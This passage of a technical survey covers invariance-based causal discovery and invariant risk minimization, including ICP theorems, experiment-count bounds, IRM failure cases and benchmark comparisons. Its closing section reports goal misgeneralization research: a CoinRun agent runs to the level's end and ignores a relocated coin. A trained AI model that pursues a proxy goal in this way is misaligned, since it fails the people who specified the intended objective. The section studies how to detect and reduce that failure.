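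Gamella and Heinze-Deml tested several ways of choosing the next experiment on 300 simulated systems, with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per experiment. Ruling out further experiments on a feature once an experiment on it had left the target's distribution unchanged worked well at every sample size. Restricting the choice to features that a regression had selected gave fast early progress but got stuck whenever the regression missed a cause. Choosing at random was slower at first but the most robust when the number of experiments was unlimited. None of these methods affects ICP's guarantee against false causes, provided the analyst divides the error level by the number of rounds planned.

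### One intervention for each feature

Peters and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, ICP finds every direct cause if each feature receives a separate intervention in at least one environment. The theorem assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise, no hidden variables, and no interventions on the target. An intervention can fix a feature at a value other than its usual mean, or shift or rescale its noise. Ten features would take ten such environments plus data collected without intervention. A single environment can replace all ten if it multiplies each feature's noise by a different random factor, as might happen when deleting one gene unintentionally affects many others.

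The argument is simplest for environments that fix a feature's value. If a set has the wrong coefficients, subtracting its forecast from Y leaves a remainder that still contains some of the features. An environment can then fix one of these features, chosen so that it influences none of the others, at a value away from its mean. This shifts the mean of the remainder, because no other feature in it can respond and cancel the change, so the set fails the stability test.

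The earlier example of cancelling paths from Peters and colleagues shows what happens without the requirement about the usual mean. There X2 = −X1 + N_2 and Y = X1 + X2 + N_Y, as if patients who breathe more pollen at work, X1, ran a stronger air filter at home. One intervention sets X1 to 0 and another sets X2 to 0, which is the usual mean of both variables. The table adds an intervention that sets X2 to 1, and gives the best forecast of Y from each set of predictors, with the variance of what remains.

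| Set | No intervention | X1 set to 0 | X2 set to 0 | X2 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0, variance 2 | 0, variance 2 | 0, variance 2 | 1, variance 2 |
| {X1} | 0, variance 2 | 0, variance 2 | X1, variance 1 | X1 + 1, variance 1 |
| {X2} | 0.5·X2, variance 1.5 | X2, variance 1 | 0, variance 2 | 1, variance 2 |
| {X1, X2} | X1 + X2, variance 1 | X1 + X2, variance 1 | X1 + X2, variance 1 | X1 + X2, variance 1 |

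With the first three environments, the empty set and {X1, X2} both pass, so ICP identifies no causes, even though each cause has had its own intervention. Setting X1 to a different value wouldn't help, because X2 would exactly offset the change. X1 doesn't respond to X2, so setting X2 to 1 avoids this problem. That intervention and the ordinary records together rule out every set except {X1, X2}.

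A second theorem from Peters and colleagues generalizes this. They call a direct cause the youngest if it influences no other direct cause. If every other direct cause influences the youngest directly, a single intervention on the youngest is enough for ICP to find all the direct causes. The theorem holds with probability one when the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, and the analyst doesn't need to know which feature is the youngest or that the environment acted on it. The condition on the graph is essential. In the earlier example with two independent causes, ICP missed one cause when the environment changed only the other.

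With limited data, the size of the intervention matters too. If X2 is set to 1, about 32 patients in each environment give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change in the mean of Y. If it is set to 0.1, the same chance requires about 3,140 in each. But a very large intervention can hide causes when the target's response levels off. In Patel's simulations of such mechanisms, once a shift in one cause had pushed the target's response into its flat region, shifts in the other causes no longer affected it. Zhang and colleagues have to assume that another coincidence does not occur, in which non-causal features exactly compensate for a cause missing from the set.

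### Causal graphs that the experiments cannot tell apart

Before running any experiments, an analyst can check whether the planned set could separate her candidate models. She starts by drawing each model as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Without interventions, two graphs allow the same distributions if they join the same pairs of variables and have arrows from unjoined variables meeting in the same places. Both rival models of the symptom score join all three pairs, so the graphs alone don't let her separate them with ordinary records.

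*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) extends this rule to experiments by deleting, for each experiment, every arrow that points into a variable the experimenter sets. Two graphs that are equivalent without interventions remain equivalent if, for every experiment, the same pairs of variables are still joined in both graphs after the deletion. Such graphs belong to the same interventional equivalence class, meaning these experiments can't distinguish them.

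Setting X deletes no arrows in either rival graph, so it cannot separate them. If Z is an effect, setting Z deletes two arrows and leaves only the one from X to Y. If Z is a cause, setting it deletes one arrow and leaves two. The resulting graphs differ, which matches the predictions in the first table. In general, an experiment separates two such graphs if they disagree about the direction of some arrow and the experimenter sets the variable at one end of that arrow but not the other.

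If X, Y and Z are all directly linked to one another, they have six possible causal orders, and data collected without intervention cannot rule out any of them. Setting Z by intervention sorts the six orders into four groups, two of which still contain two orders each. Setting X as well separates those remaining pairs.

Ordinary records matter in this scheme because they can show influences that an experiment removes. Suppose there are two variables and the only experiment sets X1. If X2 doesn't respond, either X2 causes X1 or the two are unconnected. The experiment can't show which, because setting X1 removes any influence X2 has on it. Hauser and Bühlmann therefore require that each variable be left alone in at least one environment. They also assume that there are no hidden common causes, that the analyst knows which variables each experiment set, and that setting a variable cuts it off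 from its usual causes. The last two assumptions fail for a hospital that differs from the others in some unknown way.

### How many experiments the worst case takes

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count the experiments needed to find the whole graph by considering each pair of variables separately. An experiment that randomizes only one variable in a pair shows whether it directly influences the other. An experiment that randomizes neither shows whether the two are joined at all, and one that randomizes both reveals nothing about the pair. Each pair therefore needs two experiments. Either each experiment randomizes a different one of the two variables, or one experiment randomizes a single variable and the other randomizes neither.

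If each experiment randomizes a single variable, identifying the causal structure among N variables takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, even if the experimenter uses earlier results to choose each one. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, the worst case falls to log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down.

If eight variables are numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, each of three experiments can randomize the variables with a 1 in a different position. Any two numbers differ in at least one position, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomizes one variable but not the other. Variable 7 (111) is randomized in all three experiments, so it is impossible to tell from them whether another variable influences it. A fourth round without interventions settles this.

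Randomizing several variables at once saves experiments, and the saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Sixteen variables take 15 experiments if each randomizes one variable, 7 if each can randomize up to four, and 5 if there is no limit. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) extends this work to systems whose causal variables nobody has measured directly. It proves that, for the class of models it studies, a number of environments proportional to the logarithm of the number of causal variables is still enough to recover both the variables and their graph.

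These counts assume we know exactly which variables are independent in each experiment, so they don't account for the number of patients. They also assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, feedback or selection. Finding only the direct causes of one target may take far fewer experiments, as the theorem about the youngest cause shows.

### Two extra environments for the whole graph

Far fewer environments can be enough if each one changes everything slightly. Francesco Montagna's *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* proves that a base environment and two others can identify the whole graph, however many variables it has. The mechanisms can be nonlinear, but the noise must be normal and the environments must rescale it. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, by Montagna and Francesco Locatello, drops the requirement that the noise be normal.

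A case with two variables shows how this works. Let Y = X + N_Y, and let the environments have these variances:

| | Base | First extra environment | Second extra environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Variance of N_Y | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The method uses the rate at which the logarithm of the joint density changes as one variable changes and the other is held fixed. For Y, this rate is −(Y − X) divided by the variance of N_Y. Subtracting the rate in each extra environment from the rate in the base environment gives −0.5(Y − X) and −0.75(Y − X), so the ratio of the two differences is 2/3 for every patient. For X, the differences are 0.5Y − 1.25X and 0.75Y − 1.25X, and their ratio depends on both variables. Only a variable that influences none of the others has a ratio that doesn't depend on them, so Y must come last in the causal order. With more variables, the method removes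 the last one and repeats the calculation.

The theorem requires every noise term to change across environments, including the target's, and the terms must not all change in the same proportions. If X and N_Y had both had variances of 1, 4 and 2, both ratios would have been 1.5 and the direction would have remained unknown. The theorem also requires faithfulness, an invertible relation between the noise and the measured variables, and no feedback or hidden common causes.

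Montagna and Locatello's theorem needs the noise in Y to change between environments, which is almost the opposite of what ICP needs. In the example, the residual variance of Y given X is 1, 2 and 4, so {X} fails ICP's invariance test and ICP returns nothing. Environments A and B suit ICP because they leave the noise in Y unchanged, but for the same reason they don't satisfy the theorem. An analyst who chooses environments like these can't rely on the theorem's result that two are enough.

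Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm on simulated data with 3,000 observations per environment. Its average error in causal order, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty. Four established methods did no better than random guessing, but they are designed for data from a single environment, which cannot identify the simulated systems. The test is better evidence for the theorem than for using the algorithm, which Montagna and Locatello present mainly as a check on their theory.

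Changes over time may make up for environments that vary too little. Rathod, Belsare and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity*, study methods that rely on variances and covariances. If the environments at one time reveal changes in only r of d noise terms, these methods need at least d/r time steps, which is four when r = 5 and d = 20. They also need more observations when the noise produces more extreme values. For noise that follows a Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the number of observations grows by a factor of 1 + 3/(ν − 4), which is 1.5 for ν = 10 and 4 for ν = 5.

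### From the sampled environments to the rest

Even a well-chosen set of environments is a sample from a larger class. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) ask when a relation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in the rest of the class. They describe each environment by a parameter θ, such as a hospital's summer temperature, that determines the distribution of its data.

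Their Proposition 7 shows that it is not enough for the distribution to change continuously with θ. Suppose mosquitoes spread a disease but can't breed below some temperature. The prevalence may be 0.2 in every cool hospital and rise only above the threshold. The chance of disease given a symptom is then the same in all the cool hospitals, and data from even infinitely many of them couldn't be used to predict what happens in a hot one.

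Proposition 8, the positive counterpart, assumes that each probability is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function can't stay constant over a range and then start to change. If the features and the target also take finitely many values, then for almost any two environments, whatever is invariant in both is invariant in the whole class. The exceptions are unlucky pairs, such as two hospitals on either side of a peak that happen to have the same prevalence. For the weaker linear condition that IRM uses in practice, the proof requires training environments that cover a set of positive size, such as a whole interval of θ.

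The data can't show whether the class is analytic, because that depends on environments nobody has sampled. Knowing that it is analytic wouldn't establish causation either. For example, across stations that differ only in how often pressure is low, the barometer reading predicts storms equally well at every value of θ, even though it doesn't cause them.

### What an agent must know to handle every shift

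If someone makes good decisions in all the environments that would separate the candidate causal models, we can tell from their decisions which model is right. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for agents, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

A captain near station A gains 1 by sailing on a calm day, loses 1 by sailing in a storm and gets 0 in port, so she should sail whenever the chance of a storm is below 0.5. She knows that a machine will force the barometer needle low with probability q and high otherwise, but she doesn't see the reading. If the needle causes storms, their probability is 0.1 + 0.7q, and she should stay in port once q exceeds 4/7. If pressure causes them, their probability is 0.24 whatever the machine does, and she should always sail. Her decisions at different values of q therefore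 show which model is right, and the value of q at which she switches gives some information about the strength of the effect.

Richens and Everitt use the same idea in their proof. They vary the proportions in which interventions are mixed, find where the best decision changes, and compute the causal model from those points. They first prove that the best decisions under all such mixtures determine the graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the outcome. Their second theorem covers imperfect agents, whose regret is the average payoff they lose compared with the best policy. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and very weak causal relations may be impossible to recover. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

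One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess risks well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem establishes only that causal knowledge is necessary, not that broad training will produce it. Suppose the machine forces the needle low every day. Sailing is then worth −0.6 if the needle causes storms and 0.52 if pressure does. A captain who has learned only from the records of A and B can't tell which is true, so she must stay in port with the same probability c in both cases. Her regret is 0.6(1 − c) in the first case and 0.52c in the second, and no choice of c keeps both below 0.27. Richens and Everitt accept this limit, noting that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify.

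The theorem also covers a very large class of shifts, including interventions on every variable that influences the outcome, even those the agent never observes. The shifts between states and years in census data are much narrower, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models with non-causal features predicted best in new domains. The proof applies only to decisions that don't affect the outcome through the environment, which include forecasts and diagnoses but not the choice of a treatment. It also leaves out some finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the outcome and never the best decision.

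The table lists the assumptions and environments behind each result. All the results about finding causes or graphs also assume unlimited data.

| Result | Main assumptions | Environments required |
|---|---|---|
| ICP finds all direct causes (Peters and colleagues) | Linear model, normal noise, no hidden variables, target left alone | Ordinary records plus one intervention for each feature, or one environment that randomly rescales the noise of all features |
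| ICP finds all direct causes from one intervention (Peters and colleagues) | As above; every other direct cause influences the youngest; no finely tuned coefficients | Ordinary records plus an intervention on the youngest direct cause |
| Experiments separate two otherwise equivalent graphs (Hauser and Bühlmann) | Known interventions that cut variables off from their causes; no hidden common causes | One that sets a single end of an arrow whose direction is in dispute, with every variable left alone at least once |
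| Experiments identify the whole graph (Eberhardt and colleagues) | Faithfulness; no hidden common causes, feedback or selection | In the worst case, N − 1 one variable at a time, or log₂(N) + 1, rounded down, with any number at once |
| Passive data identify the whole graph (*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*) | Invertible model, faithfulness, no hidden common causes or feedback | A base and two others in which every noise term changes, in different proportions |
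| Invariance extends to a whole class (Kamath and colleagues) | Probabilities analytic in θ; finitely many values | Almost any two; a set of positive size for the linear condition |
| Good decisions determine the causal model (Richens and Everitt) | Decisions don't affect the outcome through the environment; no finely balanced cases | Low regret under all mixtures of local interventions |

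## Judging features that a model learned by training for stability

The checks so far require separately measured variables, such as pollen, inflammation and symptom scores. A neural network that classifies photographs receives only pixels and computes its own features from them during training. Researchers have tried to make networks learn stable features by building the stability requirement into the training. A feature learned this way needs more checking than one that passed an invariance test, because the training may not have enforced the requirement and nobody has a list of the rival features that would also have met it.

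### How IRM works

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, pools the data from all environments and minimizes the average error. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. If most cows in the photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, the network can do well by recognizing grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If, however, 80 percent of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 percent in another's, the difference shows that grass is an unstable clue.

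IRM uses such differences by dividing the predictor into two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a final predictor w that turns the features into a prediction. Training minimizes the total error while requiring that, given the features from Φ, the same w be the best final predictor in every training environment.

Imposing this condition exactly is hard, because each environment adds an optimization problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and replaces the condition with a penalty. It minimizes the sum, over the training environments e, of

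R_e(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Here R_e is the average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If the derivative is zero in every environment, no rescaling would reduce the error in any of them.

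The running example shows the penalty at work, with squared error and environments A and B.

| Prediction of Y | Derivative in A | Derivative in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.778·Z | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.78 |
| 0.5·X + 0.5·Z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The prediction from Z alone has a lower error than the prediction from X, but it is too large in A and too small in B, so a strong penalty rules it out. The third prediction has no penalty and the lowest error, so both IRM and ordinary training choose it. IRM therefore keeps the effect, as does any rule that picks the most accurate passing set.

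Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a representation that meets the condition in enough training environments also meets it in all others. The proof requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation (roughly, the number of separate features it keeps). For d = 100 and r = 10, that is more than 100 environments. They call this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

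### Colored MNIST

The best-known of those experiments is Colored MNIST, the set of tinted digits described earlier. The network has to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a predictor that uses only shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, so it predicts the label better than shape does in both. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time.

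| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy but came close to the network that never saw any colour. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings, including λ, partly by accuracy in the test environment, and someone who needs IRM has no data from that environment. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random, IRM still clearly beat ordinary training on the test images. But when they picked the network that did best on IRM's own training objective, its test loss was notably worse than the loss from always predicting zero, which is halfway between the two labels.

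*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) repeats the experiment with the same two training environments and measures the worst result over possible changes in the colouring. The worst-case risk was about 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.65 for IRM, but a predictor that used only the shape would have an error rate of 0.25 whatever the colours.

### When the penalty increases the reliance on colour

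Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits to see what IRM learns. The label Y is +1 or −1, each half the time. The digit bit and the colour bit each equal Y unless noise flips them. Noise flips the digit bit 10 percent of the time in every environment. It flips the colour bit 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment. The digit therefore predicts Y better than the colour does even in training, so the task should be easier than Colored MNIST.

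The table shows each method's predictions for a digit bit of +1. The signs are reversed for a digit bit of −1. The loss is half the squared error.

| Method | Prediction, colour agrees | Prediction, colour disagrees | Loss at noise 0.2 | Loss at noise 0.25 | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, exact condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
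| IRM, practical condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact condition gives the right predictor, which ignores colour. The practical condition, a zero derivative in each environment, gives one that depends on colour even more than the predictor from ordinary training does.

To see why, let a be the prediction when the colour agrees with the digit, b the prediction when it disagrees, and c the colour's noise. The derivative is zero when

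a²(0.9 − 0.8c) + b²(0.1 + 0.8c) = a(0.9 − c) + b(c − 0.1)

1. Both sides change in a straight line as c changes. If they are equal at two values of c, they are equal at every value.
2. For that to happen, the terms that contain c must match, so 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a. Either a = b or a + b = 1.25.
3. The remaining terms must match too. If a = b, both are 0 or both are 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, one of them is 0.96 and the other 0.29.

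The practical condition therefore allows four predictors, but only the two with a = b are invariant. When the prediction is 0.29, the true average of Y is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second. This change violates the exact condition but not the practical one, because predictions that are slightly too high in some cases cancel those that are too low in others.

The first step also explains why adding more environments of the same kind does not help. Once there are two, a third rules out no more predictors. Among the four predictors, IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss, which is the wrong one unless the colour's average noise over the training environments is between 0.29 and 0.71. A stronger penalty does not help either, because as λ grows, the solution moves steadily from the ordinary training solution towards the one that relies more on colour.

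The practical harm is smaller than these losses suggest. All the non-zero predictions in the table have the sign of the digit bit, so all three predictors are right 90 percent of the time in every environment and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these noise levels, IRM and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRM's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

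In another example from the same paper, two predictors are invariant in the full sense. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second, which does worse than the first wherever θ is positive. Sampling error can also cause IRM to fail. With a digit noise of 0.25 and colour noises of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the practical condition finds the right predictor. But when Kamath and colleagues shifted these numbers by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample would, the only solution left was to predict zero every time. A moderate penalty tolerates such errors better than a strict condition, but they know of no principled way to choose the penalty's size.

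### Too few environments for the number of unstable features

The two-bit failure comes from the practical penalty, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that even the exact condition fails if there are too few environments. In their model, each feature is the label times an average, plus noise. The average changes between environments only for environmental features.

Suppose a hospital's scans have one stable feature, with an average of 1, and two environmental ones, brightness and contrast. All the noise has variance 1. The table gives the averages for patients with the label +1.

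| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Average contrast | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of brightness plus contrast | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Accuracy using the stable feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy using the sum | 99.8% | 99.8% | 8% |
| Accuracy using both | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16% |

The sum of brightness and contrast has the same distribution given the label in both training hospitals, although neither feature is stable on its own. The best rule for predicting the label from the sum is therefore the same in both hospitals, so the sum meets IRM's condition. A predictor that uses both the sum and the stable feature also meets it. IRM selects this predictor over the correct one because it has lower training error, but it is wrong 84 percent of the time in the new hospital.

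Such a combination, or projection, exists whenever the training environments don't outnumber the environmental dimensions and the environments' averages are linearly independent. If environment e has averages μ_e and noise variance σ_e², the projection p has to satisfy p·μ_e = σ_e² · m in every environment, with the same m. The best weight on the projected feature is then 2m in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and p has as many adjustable numbers as there are environmental dimensions. With one more environment than dimensions, the equations generally have no solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every linear predictor that meets the condition then doesn't use the environmental features. This requirement is milder than the one Arjovsky and colleagues had proved, but a photograph can have thousands of such dimensions, and few datasets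 come from thousands of environments.

The number of environments is still a crude guide, since copies of Hospital 1 would add nothing. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far the averages of the unstable features move between environments. In the type of shift that Rosenfeld and colleagues study, doubling this distance cuts the number of records needed per environment to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. This holds only if every combination of the unstable features shifts between environments. The hospitals don't meet this condition, because brightness and contrast each move by 2 in opposite directions, which leaves their sum unchanged.

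Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which two environments and a moderate amount of data are enough to determine the single stable feature, but the only known way to find it is an exhaustive search. Any fast method would contradict a hardness assumption about a related search problem. This result concerns only the worst case, as does the result of Gu and colleagues for measured features.

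### Predictors that look invariant on nearly all the training data

Neural networks are not linear, and for non-linear models Rosenfeld and colleagues found a worse problem. They construct a predictor as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the average of the environmental features in each training environment, large enough to hold almost all of that environment's records.
2. Inside the balls, use only the stable features.
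3. Outside them, use every feature, as ordinary training would.

In high dimensions, noise puts nearly every record at about the same distance from its average, so very few records fall outside the balls. With 1,000 environmental dimensions and balls whose squared radius is 1.5 times the typical squared distance, fewer than one training record in ten trillion does. The penalty on this predictor is therefore tiny, and nobody could distinguish it from the correct one using a realistic dataset. In a new environment whose averages are far enough from all the training averages, almost every record falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained without IRM. If the unstable relations are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

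Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting. Ordinary training also works when the new environments resemble the old ones, and IRM can fail in the same way when they don't. The theorem proves that the objective can't distinguish the two predictors, but not that training a network would arrive at the bad one, which switches rules at a boundary where there are almost no data. Experiments are needed to find out how often training does arrive at it.

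### Fake invariance

In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) call a feature fake-invariant if the target is independent of the environment given that feature and the true causes together, but not given the feature alone. The symptom score Z fits this definition in environments A and B, where {X, Z} passes and {Z} fails. Like Rosenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to having too few environments relative to the number of unstable features.

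Chen and colleagues add a small network that sorts the learned features into two groups, so that one group predicts the target well and the other predicts it badly. This would not work in the running example, because Z, an effect of inflammation, predicts it better alone than X, a cause, does. If the network had to choose between them, it would keep Z and discard X. Chen and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that fake-invariant features add nothing once the true causes are known, but an effect of the target usually does add something.

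The remedy was tested on coloured digits attached to unrelated photographs. During training, the colour and the photograph both usually matched the digit, and in the hardest test neither did. In that test, ordinary training identified 10 percent of the digits correctly, which is no better than guessing among ten. IRM reached 50 percent and the best existing method reached 66 percent. The remedy raised the best accuracy to 68 percent and, with a different set of photographs, from 58 to 62 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from existing methods.

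### Shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a November 2026 study of text classification, provides the most favourable recent evidence for IRM. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one version, they inserted a word that matched the label in 70 percent of the texts in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and none of the test texts. In the other versions, the link between shortcut and label came from a hidden common cause or from how they selected the texts.

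IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 7 to 58 percentage points. The largest gain was on film plots, where IRM reached 73 percent accuracy and ordinary training 15 percent. On texts like those in training, where the shortcut still worked, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the training environments, and it disappears when they do not differ.

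These results are compatible with the theorems because the conditions were close to ideal. Each experiment had one shortcut, and its reliability differed between the two environments, so the number of unstable directions was probably small. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it. They chose this design to isolate the effect of the objective, and they warn that a fully trained network has more freedom to satisfy the penalty without becoming stable.

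Two further tests used less artificial clues. In a collection of biographies, the subject's gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99 percent of cases in one training environment, 80 percent in the other, and none in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 percent. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8 to 47 percent, still no better than chance. Even where IRM succeeded, most of the words it relied on were not causes of a person's profession. For example, a biography mentions patients because its subject is a nurse.

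In the other test, film reviews mentioned Morgan Freeman when they were positive and Adam Sandler when they were negative. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with the misleading name from 57 to 67 percent, but lowered it from 76 to 72 percent on reviews with no added name. A weaker penalty slightly improved overall accuracy but reduced the model's reliance on names less. An analyst who doesn't know whether the link between names and sentiment will reverse has no obvious way to choose between the two penalties.

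The environments in all these tests differed in the shortcut that the researchers wanted to remove. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study of MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

When the environments are just the sources the data came from, ordinary training is hard to beat. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a collection of image datasets for comparing methods under the same conditions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes their finding that no method beat carefully tuned ordinary training on DomainBed by more than 1 percent on average. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits this result with turning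 the field's attention to how researchers evaluate methods.

The scores in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) show where IRM loses.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Average | 63.3% | 61.6% |

Most of the gap in the average comes from DomainNet, and IRM is slightly ahead on two of the five datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* makes the related criticism of such comparisons that an average over test domains can hide differences in how often methods do very badly. The purpose of training for stability is to avoid such results.

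Comparisons between papers also need care, because papers can report different scores for the same method. Chen and colleagues report an average of 64.4 percent for their best method and 61.6 percent for ordinary training, a lead of 2.8 points. Their scores for IRM are identical to those in the table, but their scores for ordinary training are lower on every dataset. Against the table's average of 63.3 percent for ordinary training, the lead would be 1.1 points.

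The pattern has continued outside image classification. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives for recognizing what people are doing from the motion of their phones. No alternative significantly beat ordinary training overall in either of two kinds of test, and several did significantly worse in one of them. The strongest alternative was ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of ordinary training, but its gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. Nastl and Hardt also found that special training methods did not beat ordinary models on census and health data.

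*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* identifies a case where pooling all the data is provably not the best approach. In this case, the relation between the features and the target differs between environments, and the analyst knows something about the environment where she will use the predictor. A predictor that uses this knowledge can do better by drawing on the differences between environments, whereas IRM discards the features whose relation to the target varies.

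Since an IRM penalty rarely improves forecasts on ordinary data, its use is no reason to trust a network's features more.

### Recovering the causes behind the pixels

Even if training succeeded and the network's predictions stayed accurate under every possible intervention, the network's internal features might not be the causes of the target. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover such causes from raw data like pixels. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that stability alone is not enough to recover them.

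In their setting, hidden variables cause the target, and the analyst sees the target and some fixed transformation of the hidden variables, such as a photograph. They assume unlimited data and interventions that can set all the hidden variables to any values. Under these conditions, the predictor with the best worst-case performance is unique and correct. But it has two steps, one from the photograph to internal features and one from those features to the target, and the data don't determine what each step should be.

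For example, suppose inflammation is Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, where Z1 is pollen and Z2 is smoke. One network could compute Z1 and Z2 and add them. Another could compute the total, T = Z1 + Z2, and the difference, D = Z1 − Z2, and predict Y = T. The two networks make identical predictions in every environment. Removing the smoke changes both T and D, but someone who read the second network's features as causes would conclude that inflammation has a single cause, T, and that D is irrelevant.

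Assuming a linear last step hardly helps. The second network could store D³ instead of D and still predict Y = T, because the linear step restricts only the one combination of features that the prediction uses. Bing and colleagues therefore regard invariance as insufficient without further restrictions, for example on how the hidden variables produce the pixels. This is not a problem for someone who only wants forecasts, since the predictions are right whichever features the network uses.

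### The coin at the end of the level

Training on varied environments can leave the same ambiguity about what a system pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generated the levels, so the obstacles, enemies and backgrounds varied widely, but the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere in new levels, the network often ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skill.

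Each level is an environment in the sense used here, and in every level, reaching the coin and reaching the end predicted the reward equally well. More levels of the same kind could not have separated the two, just as more weather stations with working barometers could not separate the needle from the pressure. But when Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random position in a few percent of the training levels, the network ignored the coin much less often.

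If only 1 percent of levels have a displaced coin, though, a network that always runs to the end still succeeds in at least 99 percent, so ordinary training does little to correct it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied training on the levels where the network falls furthest short of the best possible result, which would include those with a displaced coin. They proved that fully minimizing this worst shortfall prevents the network from keeping the wrong goal, while nearly maximizing the average reward does not. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than training on random levels, but they did not always find the right policy. The approach also needs a generator that can produce levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one.

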